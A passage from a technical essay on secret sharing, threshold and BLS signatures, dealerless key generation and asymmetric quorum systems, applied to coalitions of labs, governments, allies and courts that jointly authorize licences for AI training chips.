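A and C can authorize because C has both pads in A's copy, but A and S cannot because S lacks $\omega_S$. L's copy has one more pad than A's, and only S and C together can remove all three.

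To see that this always works, let $U$ be the masking-side members of an authorized coalition and $D$ its disclosure-side members. If a pad $\omega_T$ appears in $m_U$, then $U\cup T$ is unauthorized. So $D$ cannot fit inside $T$, because the whole coalition would then fit inside an unauthorized set. Some member of $D$ is therefore outside $T$ and has the pad. The coalition has every pad in $m_U$ and can recover the key. Now let $U$ and $D$ be the corresponding members of an unauthorized coalition. Nobody in $D$ has $\omega_D$, and it appears in every masked copy the coalition can read, because any part of $U$ together with $D$ is also unauthorized. That missing pad hides the key in all of those copies.

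With four holders, this method gives S and C three elements each and A and L two each, for a total of ten, twice as many as the matrix above uses. Nir's method has the advantage in larger groups because it needs only the subsets of each half, about $2^{n/2}$ of them, whereas the earlier method needed a piece for each of many coalitions of the whole group.

### Why linear schemes cannot do better

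No linear scheme can have an exponent below one half, by a counting argument. A matrix with $m$ rows never needs more than $m$ columns, so over a field with $q$ elements there are at most $q^{m^2}$ matrices, each with $n^m$ ways to assign its rows to holders. Any collection of coalitions of size $n/2$ can be the minimal authorized sets of a rule, which for twenty holders already gives $2^{184{,}756}$ different rules. Each rule needs a different combination of matrix and assignment, so $m^2$ has to be nearly as large as $2^n$, and $m$ has to be nearly $2^{n/2}$.

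This argument fixes the field in advance, and a larger field allows more matrices. In the September 2026 revision of *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, Nir removed this restriction by proving the same bound for all fields at once. The previous bound of this kind was only $2^{n/3}$.

Non-linear schemes can do slightly better. The September revision gives an exponent of 0.494, down from 0.496 in August and 0.585 before that. The August version explains the method, which breaks a rule into three parts: one for small minimal authorized sets, one for large maximal unauthorized sets, and one for coalitions of roughly half the holders. The new linear schemes handle the first two parts efficiently, and a non-linear scheme from 2020 handles the third. Earlier proofs that non-linear schemes beat linear ones in the worst case relied on unproven hypotheses or covered only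 restricted families of rules.

This gain matters very little for keyholders. With twenty holders, the two exponents give $2^{10}$ and about $2^{9.9}$, and the lower-order factors omitted here are probably larger than the difference. A non-linear scheme also lacks the property that makes it easy to sign with shares.

### How much any scheme must cost

For schemes of every kind, the known lower bounds are far weaker. Csirmaz showed in the 1990s that some rules for $n$ holders need a total share size of order $n^2/\log n$ times the size of the key. Williamson (2026), in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, removed the logarithm, with a proof whose main argument ChatGPT 5.6 Sol helped to construct. For every multiple of 3 from 9 upwards, there is an explicit rule whose shares must total at least

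$$\frac{n^2}{9}+\frac{2n}{3}$$

times the size of the key.

The smallest case has nine holders, who could be three labs, three regulators and three judges. Each judge pairs the labs with the regulators in a different way. A coalition may authorize if it contains a judge and at least one member of each of that judge's three pairs. By Williamson's bound, the shares must total at least $9+6=15$ keys' worth, so the average holder needs more than one and a half keys' worth, and at least one lab or regulator needs two.

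But the rule can be written as a formula with seven letters per judge, so Benaloh and Leichter's method needs only 21 pieces. For larger groups of this type, the formula is always within a factor of two of the lower bound.

Williamson's proof combines the same basic entropy inequalities as the proof of Capocelli and colleagues. Those inequalities cannot prove a lower bound above order $n^2$, so a higher one will require a different method. The worst case for unrestricted schemes is known only to lie between $n^2$ and $2^{0.494n}$.

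More is known about linear schemes. Li credits Robere, Pitassi, Rossman and Cook with the first explicit rule for which these schemes need exponentially large shares. Cutting the key into halves and sharing them together reduced the largest share for the four-holder rule, but sharing many parts together does not prevent exponential growth for every rule. Khazaei (2026), in *Rank Measures and Exponential Lower Bounds for Multilinear Secret Sharing*, gives explicit rules for which share size relative to the key stays exponential over every finite field.

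Compute keys are more likely to have five holders than fifty, and for that number researchers know how small the shares can be in most cases. *General versus linear secret sharing under statistical security* (Khazaei, 2026) considers 157 access structures for five holders. For 140 of them, linear schemes already achieve the smallest shares that the basic entropy inequalities allow. For at least fifteen of the other seventeen, non-linear schemes can use smaller shares than the best linear ones if the designer accepts a negligible chance of error or leakage. In one of those cases, the largest share under the best linear scheme is about 1.667 (5/3) times the size of the key. The best non-linear schemes reduce this to less than 1.6502 times, but cannot reduce it below about 1.556 (14/9).

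### What this means for keyholders

With twenty holders, ten on each side, Nir's construction gives each holder on the disclosure side 512 pads and one masked copy of the key. That is 513 elements, or about 16 kilobytes for a 256-bit key, and it is enough for any twenty-holder rule that anyone could write down. Storage becomes a problem only for much larger groups:

| Holders | Most elements any holder needs | Size for a 256-bit key |
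|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 160 bytes |
| 10 | 17 | 544 bytes |
| 20 | 513 | 16 kilobytes |
| 40 | 524,289 | 17 megabytes |
| 60 | 536,870,913 | 17 gigabytes |

So share size does not restrict keyholder design, and it is not a reason to choose a threshold over a rule that better fits the designer's suspicions. Even the 3 megabytes of the 1987 method would fit on any memory stick. Capocelli and colleagues warn that a system's security degrades as the amount of secret information grows, and larger shares take more work to back up and refresh. But for the four-holder rule, the increase is only from 256 bits to 384.

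If a group ever grew to sixty holders with no pattern to their rule, it could also give up perfect secrecy, which licence signatures don't have either. *Succinct Computational Secret Sharing for Monotone Circuits* (Lu, Nassar and Waters, 2025) constructs shares that are secure only against attackers with limited computing power. Unlike the shares in earlier schemes of this kind, these don't grow with the size of the circuit describing the rule. The construction depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a demanding technique for scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from.

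A rule would become too long for people to review well before it became too large to store. A twenty-holder rule can have as many as 184,756 minimal authorized sets, and a legislature could not debate such a list or check it for mistakes. Any rule that governments could negotiate and ratify would have to be short enough to read. Benaloh and Leichter's method creates one piece for each time a holder appears in the written rule, so a short rule needs few pieces.

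## From shares to a signed compute licence

Once the holders have shares of the licensing key, they need a way to sign without rebuilding it, since anyone who kept a copy of the rebuilt key could sign alone. The public key in Petrie's chips is fixed, so a copy kept from signing the first licence could be used to authorize later training runs for as long as any of the chips worked.

The holders can avoid rebuilding the key in two ways. Either each holder signs with its own key and the chip checks whether the signers form an authorized coalition, or the holders use their shares to produce one ordinary signature together.

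### Letting the chip check the coalition

If every holder has its own key, the chip has to store four public keys and the four-holder rule. A licence is then a bundle of signatures on the same nonce. The chip checks each signature and then checks whether the signers satisfy $A(L \text{ or } C)$ or $LSC$.

The formula itself needs only five logic gates, whereas Petrie estimates about 9,000 for a compact circuit that checks signatures made with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm. Storing the extra keys and checking two or three signatures per licence instead of one add more overhead than the formula does. In return, anyone who sees the licence can see who approved it, and nobody has to trust a dealer. The main drawback is that the rule is fixed in the circuit, so changing it means replacing the chips.

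Petrie's design could avoid the extra checking, though he doesn't mention this. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks. Each block would perform a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, only while it had its own licence. An attacker would therefore have to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip. A block needs only about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

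Since the chip works only if all its blocks have licences, different blocks can check for different holders. The longer formula for the four-holder rule was

$$(L \text{ or } C)(A \text{ or } C)(A \text{ or } S)(A \text{ or } L).$$

A designer could make one type of block for each bracket. Each block would store two public keys and still check only one ordinary signature, from either holder. Signatures from A and L would license every block, but signatures from A and S would leave the "L or C" blocks without a licence, so the chip wouldn't run. The five-holder rule would need eight types of block, with two keys each. This design reduces redundancy somewhat, because a thief with A's key would have to break only the quarter of the blocks that require L or C.

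### One signature from several shares

Joint signing is simplest with BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) signatures. The signer converts the message into an element $h$ of a large mathematical group and raises it to the power of the secret key $K$, so the signature is $h^K$. Multiplying powers of $h$ adds their exponents, so the holders can combine linear shares without revealing them.

Small numbers show how this works for the four-holder rule. Let the key be 7 again, shared using the five-row matrix described earlier, with $r_1=2$ and $r_2=8$. Suppose the nonce converts to $h=4$, and do the multiplication modulo 23. Powers of 4 then repeat every eleven steps, so the pieces of the key can stay modulo 11. Each holder raises 4 to the power of each of its pieces:

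| Holder | Piece of the key | Contribution to the signature |
|---|---|---|
| A | $K-r_1=5$ | $4^5\equiv 12$ |
| A | $K-r_2\equiv 10$ | $4^{10}\equiv 6$ |
| L | $r_1=2$ | $4^2\equiv 16$ |
| C | $r_2=8$ | $4^8\equiv 9$ |
| S | $K+r_1-2r_2\equiv 4$ | $4^4\equiv 3$ |

To recover the key, L, S and C would take S's piece, subtract L's and add twice C's. To sign, they instead multiply S's contribution by the square of C's and divide by L's. The three minimal coalitions get

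$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A and L:}&\quad 12\cdot 16\equiv 8,\\
\text{A and C:}&\quad 6\cdot 9\equiv 8,\\
\text{L, S and C:}&\quad 3\cdot 9^2/16\equiv 8 \pmod{23}.
\end{aligned}$$

This is the signature that the whole key would have produced, since $4^7\equiv 8$.

With numbers this small, anyone could work back from L's 16 to its piece, 2. A real BLS group has roughly $2^{255}$ elements, and nobody knows a practical way to do this in a group that size with an ordinary computer. The coalition's signature approves only this licence, because another licence would have a new nonce, which converts to a new $h$.

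The chip checks the signature using the public key $g^K$, where $g$ is a fixed public element, and a function called a pairing. The pairing confirms that $h^K$ and $g^K$ have the same exponent without revealing it. If the dealer also publishes $g$ raised to the power of each piece, anyone can check each contribution in the same way. If a holder lies about its share, whoever combines the contributions can then identify the false one instead of just getting an invalid result.

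However, the contributions don't prove who took part. Anyone who has A's 12 and 6 and L's 16 can compute the signature, 8, and then C's contribution, $8/6\equiv 9$, even though C never signed anything. To keep reliable records, each holder should also sign its contribution with a personal key. Those records could later show that A had approved two contradictory rules. But nothing forces a coalition to publish them, and the finished signature is the same whichever coalition made it. If the public needs to know who approved a training run, separate signatures are better.

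### What joint signing costs

Cryptographers had described such schemes for years, but Alpos and Cachin were the first to implement and time them for general access structures, in *Do Not Trust in Numbers* (2023). In their system, an administrator writes the rule in a text file as a formula of nested thresholds, and software converts it into a matrix. One of their examples, the rule of a real participant in the Stellar blockchain, becomes a matrix with 25 rows and 15 columns.

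*Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions* (Alpos, 2023), the doctoral thesis that contains the full version, compares a simple majority with two more complicated rules. One divides the holders between two organizations, and the other arranges them in a grid and requires whole rows and columns. The choice of rule did not affect the time needed to make or check one contribution. Combining the contributions took moderately longer for the complicated rules, because the software must first work out how to combine them, but it was still much faster than checking every holder's signature separately.

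Recovering a shared secret took up to twice as long with a matrix as with Shamir's polynomial, even for the same majority rule. But checking a single share was often faster under the complicated rules, because their matrices contain many zeros. The timings exclude network delays, which for governments would be far longer than the arithmetic, and deliberation, which would take longer still.

Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If a contribution takes a millisecond, each holder that signs needs about two dozen processor cores, which is affordable. But no official can consider 23,000 requests a second, so the institution would have to approve a policy and let a machine apply it. That machine would have to keep the institution's share online, and anyone who broke into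 it would control the share without persuading or bribing any official.

### Signatures that a chip can check

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, which is harder to sign with jointly. An ECDSA signer multiplies the key by the inverse of a fresh random secret, and holders of linear shares can't multiply two shared secrets without exchanging more messages. BLS avoids this multiplication, but a circuit that computes its pairings would be considerably larger.

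Schnorr signatures look like a good compromise. The signer adds a random secret to a known multiple of the key, so linear shares work, and checking the signature takes much the same arithmetic as ECDSA. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a specification from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), describes how to sign this way in two rounds of messages. It covers only thresholds, so somebody would have to adapt it to the four-holder rule and prove the result secure. *tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal prepared for the US standards agency NIST, has the same limitation, though ordinary BLS software can check its signatures.

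A large quantum computer could forge ECDSA, Schnorr and BLS signatures, so Petrie recommends that some blocks use quantum-resistant methods. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026) presents the first threshold scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature that NIST has standardized.

Petrie also sketches blocks that use no cryptography. The authorizer and the block store the same 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that the licence must contain. Sharing each bit separately, using Benaloh and Leichter's method, could let a coalition control these blocks too. Rebuilding is safe here as long as the holders rebuild only the 50 bits that the licence reveals anyway.

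*Silent Threshold Cryptography from Pairings* (Waters and Wu, 2025) describes a scheme that combines features of separate and joint signing. Each holder chooses its own key, and anyone can then merge the public keys and the rule into one short verification key, without a dealer or any interaction among the holders. The scheme works for any formula made of ANDs and ORs, and for combinations of thresholds, such as a majority in each of two chambers. The final signature has three group elements and takes three pairings to check, however long the formula is.

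The scheme needs public parameters that someone must generate honestly in advance. Waters and Wu also prove it secure only against attackers who choose their targets beforehand. Because a new rule produces a new verification key, the scheme suits a programmable processor better than a fixed circuit.

*Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions* (Branco and Malavolta, 2025) shows that joint signing requires only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is the weakest assumption that could be enough. The construction also extends to general access structures, but it is mainly of theoretical interest.

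### Creating the key without a dealer

A dealer who picks the key and hands out the shares knows the key and could sign alone, as could someone who rebuilt it. The holders can do without a dealer if each picks a random number and shares it using the same matrix. Suppose A picks 2, L picks 6, S picks 1 and C picks 9. Each holder adds up the pieces it receives. Because the scheme is linear, the sums are valid shares of the key, $2+6+1+9=18\equiv 7$. L and S know their own numbers but learn nothing about A's and C's, so they don't know the key, and neither does anybody else. Alpos sketches this method but leaves a formal description for future work.

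A dishonest dealer could hand out inconsistent pieces, so that A and L would sign with one key and A and C with another. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In a simple version, the dealer publishes $g^K$, $g^{r_1}$ and $g^{r_2}$. For the shares in the table above, with $g=3$, these are 2, 9 and 6 modulo 23. A's first piece should be $K-r_1$, so A checks that 3 raised to that piece equals $2/9\equiv 13$. The piece is 5, and $3^5\equiv 13$, so the check passes. Publishing $g^K$ reveals nothing new, because it is already the public key.

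A holder who receives a bad piece complains publicly, and the dealer must then reveal valid pieces or be disqualified. Alpos's version requires a broadcast channel, a known time limit for messages, and Q2, which ensures that there are always enough honest holders to recover the secret. *On Computational VSS for General Access Structures* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that work for any access structure that satisfies Q2, including one based on hash functions that could resist quantum computers.

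### Refreshing shares and replacing holders

The holders can use the same technique to refresh their shares. They jointly share the number 0 and add the new pieces to the old ones. If the new random values are 3 and 1, A's pieces change from 5 and 10 to 2 and 9, L's from 2 to 5, C's from 8 to 9, and S's from 4 to 5. A's first piece and L's piece still add up to $2+5=7$, so neither the key nor the chips have to change.

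If the holders refresh their shares in June, the attacker who copies A's share in March and L's in September has 5 from A and 5 from L. These add up to 10 instead of 7, and because the adjustment was random, they reveal nothing about the key. For this protection to work, every honest holder must delete its old pieces. A holder that was offline in June would also have pieces that no longer match the others', so the others would have to help it get current ones.

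An authorized coalition can also move the key to a new set of holders. To replace the four-holder rule with the five-holder rule, A shares its 5 among all five holders according to the new rule, and L does the same with its 2. Each holder adds the pieces it receives, which gives a sharing of 7 under the five-holder rule. The chips need no update. However, nobody can verify that holders have deleted their old shares, so A and C could keep theirs and continue to sign together, although the new rule also requires B. If only a corruptible set keeps its old shares, the safety of the old rule still protects the key.

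The schemes by Francati and colleagues avoid this procedure because they can add holders without anyone updating old shares. But they rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far from practical, and they recover a secret instead of signing with it.

### Who may change the rule

A and L didn't need anyone else's consent to give the key to five new holders. They could also have shared it between themselves under a rule that excluded everyone else, or rebuilt the key. Shares of the licensing key can't prevent this, because any coalition that can sign with a key can also pass it on. To make changing the rule harder than signing a licence, a treaty needs a second key with its own access structure.

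The chip would then store the public half of this root key, and the root key would sign a certificate naming the current licensing key. Any coalition that can use the root key can certify its own licensing key and then license whatever it likes. The root key's rule should therefore authorize only coalitions that can already sign licences. Suppose licences follow the five-holder rule but any three of the five holders can use the root key. L, S and C cannot sign a licence without an ally, but they could certify a new licensing key that they alone control.

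Requiring all five signatures for a change would close this loophole, but would also let an ally that defected veto its own removal. The holders outside each corruptible set should be able to replace its members, which is liveness applied to rule changes. The five-holder rule allows this, since B, L, S and C can replace A, while A, B and C can replace L and S. It also prevents contradictory changes because it has the overlaps that Q3 makes possible.

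This may be politically hard to accept, because two allies and a court could legally remove a lab and its own government from control of the lab's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects major states to insist on vetoes for similar reasons. It warns that under majority voting, other states could slow down a kind of chip used mainly by one country, or force a leading developer to share its technology. But if every approver has a veto, the one most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be.

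The flexHEG reports leave the choice of coalitions open. Petrie and colleagues say that rule updates would need signatures from "some key states, or some large majority of all participating states". Choosing between these very different rules requires a view about which states might collude. The reports neither list suspected coalitions nor give a procedure for removing an approver. The flexHEG guarantee processor is programmable, so it could check separate signatures against a formula for whatever rule the states chose. Petrie's small fixed blocks are better suited to joint signing.

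### When the coalition stalls

FlexHEG rules expire because owners could otherwise keep the old rules and install only the changes that gave them more freedom. Expiry requires a clock in each device. Petrie's blocks, as described, have no clock, so the holders of a root key would have to keep signing certificates for fresh nonces, just as they would for licences.

To stop a disagreement about new rules from shutting every chip down, some of the approvers can extend the current version, and the theory of blocking coalitions suggests which ones. Suppose the coalitions that can extend the old rules are exactly those that can block a change. If every holder signs either the change or the extension, one of the two must succeed, because when the supporters of the change are too few to pass it, everyone else forms a blocking coalition. If changes must be unanimous, this means that any single approver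 can extend, which is the simplest option that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers. Under the five-holder rule, it means any pair except LS and SC. (A holder that signs neither can still cause a shutdown. If A is silent, B and L want the change, and S and C don't, neither side has enough signatures.)

But this arrangement doesn't prevent the secret extensions that the report warns about. A, B and C could adopt a stricter rule, and A could then extend the old rule with L. If L hasn't heard about the change, only A has acted dishonestly.

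Choosing different blocking coalitions doesn't help. If any member $x$ is removed from a minimal blocking coalition, the remaining members can't block, so some quorum includes none of them. That quorum and the original coalition share only $x$. If $x$ is corrupt, it can sign both the change and the extension. Each of the five holders might be corrupt, so the designer has to accept either the risk of a shutdown or the risk of a secret extension.

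Hardware might remove this dilemma. The same flexHEG report suggests keeping each approver's key inside a tamper-proof processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. The report leaves the details to further research.

The length of the licence determines how long the holders have to settle a dispute. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that there is time to repair a broken connection. If owners renew seven-day licences every day, each chip has at least six days left when the coalition stalls, but a data center can also keep running for six or seven days after the coalition decides to stop it. A week is long enough to repair a cable, but probably too short to settle a dispute between governments or obtain a court ruling. For ordinary services, a licence closer to the three months that the flexHEG reports suggest for rule updates seems more sensible.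 For a new training run, a short licence is better, because a stall would only delay the run.

Petrie's blocks count operations instead of days, so a lightly used chip would last longer. A power cut would be worse, because it wipes out the allowance and a stalled coalition could not restart the chip. But because each valid licence adds to the allowance, an owner on good terms with the current coalition could collect a hundred in a row and then ignore later refusals. The block could prevent this by capping the stored allowance, but Petrie doesn't mention a cap.

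His threat analysis doesn't cover holders who have working keys and connections but refuse to sign, and he leaves how authorizers make decisions outside the paper's scope. The quorum he suggests to prevent theft can produce a stalemate when authorizers disagree, which can't happen with a sole authorizer.

Petrie and colleagues propose limiting the harm from a stall with a baseline ruleset, which a device would fall back on when its licence or set of rules expires. The baseline would always allow small clusters of chips and specific workloads that authorities have approved as safe, such as running a particular model. A stalled coalition would then hold up new training runs but leave most existing services working. They consider this technically very challenging, partly because nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections to the baseline. Approving a model permanently is also risky,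 because its dangers may become clear only long after release.

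## Asymmetric quorums: when holders distrust different coalitions

Every design so far has used a single list of corruptible sets that all the holders accept, but real holders might not accept one. The five-holder list includes LS and SC, so the state executive would have to sign a treaty saying that it might conspire with its own lab or capture its own court. Ally One might consider its own defection unthinkable and Ally Two's quite likely. A holder could sign a list it doesn't believe to reach agreement, but it would then have to treat decisions as settled based on signatures it doesn't trust.

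Asymmetric quorums let each holder keep its own list of coalitions it distrusts and judge for itself when a decision is settled. They suit decisions that the holders carry out themselves. For example, each government could install a new limit on training runs in its own data centers once it considers the limit settled. Asymmetric quorums don't help with single licences, because a chip checks one rule regardless of whom each holder distrusts. The theory comes from research on secure computation and blockchains, and its application to keyholders is hypothetical.

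### One list for each holder

Damgård, Desmedt, Fitzi and Nielsen introduced the idea in 2007, for secure computation over networks where messages arrive on time. In 2019, Cachin and Tackmann turned it into a theory of quorums for asynchronous networks in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*. They mainly wanted to understand how the blockchain networks Ripple and Stellar, which let participants choose whom to trust, relate to established theory. Alpos and colleagues later added protocols for consensus and for tossing a shared random coin.

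An asymmetric fail-prone system gives each holder $i$ its own fail-prone system $\mathcal F_i$. Holder $i$ assumes that all the corrupt holders belong to one of the sets in $\mathcal F_i$. The coalitions that $i$ considers corruptible, written $\mathcal F_i^*$, are these sets and all the smaller ones inside them. Each holder also has its own quorums, which must satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{Consistency:}\quad Q_i\cap Q_j\not\subseteq F_{ij}\quad\text{for any quorums } Q_i \text{ of } i \text{ and } Q_j \text{ of } j, \text{ and any } F_{ij}\in\mathcal F_i^*\cap\mathcal F_j^*.$$

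$$\text{Availability:}\quad \text{for every } F_i\in\mathcal F_i, \text{ holder } i \text{ has a quorum } Q_i \text{ with } Q_i\cap F_i=\varnothing.$$

Availability is the same as before, except that each holder considers only its own suspicions. Consistency now compares the quorums of different holders, and it counts only the suspicions they share. The overlap must not fit inside any coalition that both holders consider corruptible, so at least one of the two must be sure that the overlap includes somebody honest. Senn and Cachin (2025) describe the condition in much the same way in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*. (The prose in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* says that both holders must believe this, but the formula requires only one.)

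This is enough to protect two holders whose lists are both correct. Both lists allow for the coalition that is actually corrupt, so the two holders' quorums must share at least one member outside it.

### The B3 condition

Suitable quorums exist exactly when the lists satisfy B3:

$$F_i\cup F_j\cup F_{ij}\neq P\quad\text{for all holders } i,j \text{ and all } F_i\in\mathcal F_i,\ F_j\in\mathcal F_j,\ F_{ij}\in\mathcal F_i^*\cap\mathcal F_j^*.$$

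Any set from one holder's list, any set from another's, and any coalition that both suspect must together leave somebody out.

The proof follows the one for Q3, except that both holders must suspect the third set. If $F_i$, $F_j$ and $F_{ij}$ together include everyone, availability guarantees $i$ a quorum outside $F_i$ and $j$ a quorum outside $F_j$. Any holder in both quorums must be in $F_{ij}$, so consistency fails. Conversely, if B3 holds, the complements of the sets on each holder's list can serve as its quorums. The overlap of two holders' quorums can't fit inside any $F_{ij}$, because the three sets would then together include everyone, which B3 rules out.

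Damgård and colleagues stated this result without proof, and Cachin and Tackmann proved it. When $i=j$, B3 reduces to Q3 for a single list, so each holder's list must satisfy Q3 on its own.

### Five holders with their own suspicions

Suppose that L, C, A and B each take the earlier common list (LS, SC, A and B) and strike out the sets that include themselves. The complements give them these quorums:

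| Holder | Corruptible sets on its list | Its quorums |
|---|---|---|
| L | SC, A, B | ABL, BLSC, ALSC |
| C | LS, A, B | ABC, BLSC, ALSC |
| A | LS, SC, B | ABC, ABL, ALSC |
| B | LS, SC, A | ABC, ABL, BLSC |

The state executive has a different list, L and AB, because it suspects the lab and worries that the two allies might act as a bloc. Its quorums are ABSC and LSC.

B3 now fails because AB, SC and L together include all five holders. AB is on S's list, SC is on A's list, and both S and A consider L corruptible.

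S is willing to settle a decision with L and C, because it fears that neither ally will cooperate. A is willing to settle one with B and L, because it fears that the executive has captured the court. L is the only member of both quorums. If L is corrupt, it can join S and C in signing a loose limit on training runs, and join A and B in signing a strict one. S then installs the loose limit in its data centers while A installs the strict one. This happens even though everyone except L behaved honestly and both S and A had foreseen that L might be corrupt.

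Choosing other quorums doesn't help. Availability requires S to have a quorum inside LSC and A to have one inside ABL, so the two quorums can share only L. S and B have the same problem.

The parties can at least tell from the failure which suspicions they must negotiate. One solution is for S to suspect the allies separately, which changes its list to L, A and B. Every set on every list then fits inside LS, SC, A or B. No three of those together include everyone, which is why the common list satisfied Q3 and why B3 now holds. But S can no longer settle anything without an ally.

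Another solution is for S to keep suspecting the allied bloc AB but stop suspecting the lab. S's only corruptible set is then AB, and its only quorum is LSC. The only suspect S now shares with A is B, and the only one it shares with B is A. AB and SC together leave out only L, and neither shared suspect adds it, so B3 holds. By contrast, a common list containing LS, SC and AB would fail Q3, because together those sets include everyone. If the lab is corrupt, however, it can still get S and A to settle contradictory limits, because S's list was wrong.

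The two allies could also give way, but both would have to drop SC from their lists because S clashes with each of them.

### Wise holders, naive holders and guilds

When holders use separate lists instead of a shared one, the lists can be right for some honest holders and wrong for others. Cachin and Tackmann call an honest holder wise if its list allows for the coalition that is actually corrupt, and naive if it doesn't. No holder can be certain whether it is wise or naive, because nobody inside the system knows exactly who is corrupt.

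A guild is a set of wise holders that contains at least one quorum for each of its members, so they can settle decisions among themselves. Here is what happens in several cases if S suspects L, A and B separately:

| Actually corrupt | Wise | Naive | Largest guild |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A, B, S, C | none | ABSC |
| A | B, L, S, C | none | BLSC |
| C | A, B, L | S | ABL |
| L and S | A, B, C | none | ABC |
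| S and C | A, B, L | none | ABL |
| A and B | none | L, S, C | none |

In the third row, the executive is naive because it never considered that the court might be corrupt. All of its quorums include C, so the court can keep S waiting forever by refusing to sign. L, A and B can still settle decisions without S or C. S could avoid this by adding C to its list, and B3 would still hold because C fits inside SC.

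In the last row, all the honest holders assumed that the allies would not both be corrupt, so there is no guild. There would still be no guild if S had chosen AB as its only suspicion, because S would be wise but its only quorum would include L and C, who are naive.

A wise holder can also be harmed by another holder's mistake. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* gives an example in which five processes store copies of a value, and processes 2 and 4 are faulty. Process 3's list allows for this, but process 1's list allows for only one fault. Process 1 stores a new value and stops when every process except process 3 has confirmed it. When process 3 then reads the value, its own copy is out of date, and processes 2 and 4 also send it the old value. These three processes are a quorum for process 3, so it accepts the old value. If the value were a list of stolen keys, a holder whose suspicions were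 correct could keep accepting signatures made with a key that another holder had withdrawn.

### What a guild is for

Cachin and Tackmann adapted two standard broadcast protocols to separate lists, and only one of them needs a guild. In the simpler protocol, consistent broadcast, each honest holder repeats what it heard from the sender to everyone else and waits for matching messages from one of its quorums. Suppose L and S are corrupt, and L announces one rule change to A and B and a different one to C. L then repeats the first change to A but sends nothing more to B. A has matching messages from A, B and L, so it treats the change as settled. B has matching messages only from itself and A, and C has only its own message for the second change, so both may wait forever. Consistent broadcast permits this outcome because it guarantees only that no two wise holders settle different things.

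Reliable broadcast adds another round, in which A says that it is ready and waits until a whole quorum says the same. A holder that has not yet said it is ready does so once it has heard this from a blocking coalition, a group that includes at least one member of each of its quorums. If L and S stay silent in this round, nobody settles the change. If either tells B or C that it is ready, that holder says so too, then the other of the two does, and A, B and C all settle the same change. They can finish without L or S because their guild, ABC, is a quorum for each of them.

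B3 alone doesn't guarantee that such protocols will finish. Li, Chan and Lesani proved, in a slightly different model, that consistency and availability are not enough for reliable broadcast or consensus. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* that earlier protocols also assumed a guild for this reason, but that a weaker requirement called depth can be enough.

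Designers also cannot always adapt an existing protocol by replacing its quorums with asymmetric ones. In *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust (Extended Version)*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) tried this with a protocol called gather, in which participants exchange collections of values for three rounds. With ordinary thresholds, all participants end up with a large set of values in common, but with asymmetric quorums they may not, so the replacement protocol needs extra communication steps.

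### Who checks the lists?

Somebody has to see all the lists to check B3. *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trusted third party could collect the lists, check them and send everyone the combined result. A treaty secretariat could do this for keyholders, but S would learn that four other holders suspect it, and of what. If the secretariat reported only whether the lists were compatible, the holders could still use the broadcast protocols, where each holder needs to know only its own quorums, but some consensus protocols require the full set of lists.

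Without a third party, the holders have to exchange their lists directly, and a corrupt holder can give different holders different versions of its list. It can also stall the agreement by choosing a list that conflicts with the others. A secretariat could detect the conflict but could not tell whether the holder really distrusted the coalitions it listed.

Senn and Cachin call the general problem a Catch-22, since participants need some mutual trust before they can agree on whom to trust. They propose that participants choose from lists constructed to be compatible. Their main example is a grid like Cachin's, with one server for every combination of operating system and location. Each server selects one of these attributes as the better predictor of failures, and can then tolerate many faults linked to that attribute and a few other faults. An attribute is useful only if it has at least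 four values, so two attributes require at least sixteen servers.

Five institutions can't fill such a grid, but they could still choose their suspicions from a fixed list. If the list contained LS, SC, A, B and their subsets, B3 would hold whatever each holder chose. S would then have to stop guarding against the allied bloc AB, which isn't on the list.

### Stellar's quorum slices

Stellar and the XRP Ledger, which is Ripple's network, already let participants choose whom to trust. According to Senn and Cachin, Ripple's currency was the third largest cryptocurrency by market value in August 2025, and Stellar's was the eighth.

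A participant in Stellar chooses quorum slices instead of listing suspects. A slice is a group whose agreement is enough to convince that participant. A quorum in Stellar is a set that contains a slice for each of its members, so it depends on all their choices.

The difference would matter to S and A. If the holders used their quorums as slices and S kept its original list, L and AB, then LSC would be a slice for S. It would not be a quorum in Stellar's sense, because every slice that L or C accepts includes an ally. S would therefore have to wait for A or B as well, and its smallest quorums would be ALSC, BLSC and ABSC. Each of these shares an ally with A's quorum ABL, so L could no longer get S and A to settle contradictory limits by itself. But S also could not settle anything if both allies refused, which is the case it wanted LSC to cover. Under asymmetric quorums, checking B3 would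 have revealed this conflict in advance, whereas Stellar's definition resolves it by overriding S's preference.

Cachin and Tackmann point out two other formal differences. When all participants make the same choices, the asymmetric model produces an ordinary Byzantine quorum system, but Stellar's model does not. Established protocols also can't be applied directly to Stellar's model. In an example from Stellar's white paper, four top-tier nodes each require any three of the four, themselves included, and each middle-tier node requires itself and any two top-tier nodes. If a storage protocol used these slices as its quorums, one middle-tier node could store a new value with top-tier nodes 1 and 2, and another could read the old value from nodes 3 and 4. Stellar's full quorums avoid this because each includes at least three of the four top-tier nodes, so any two quorums share at least two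 nodes. But a protocol has to take other participants' slices into account to find these quorums.

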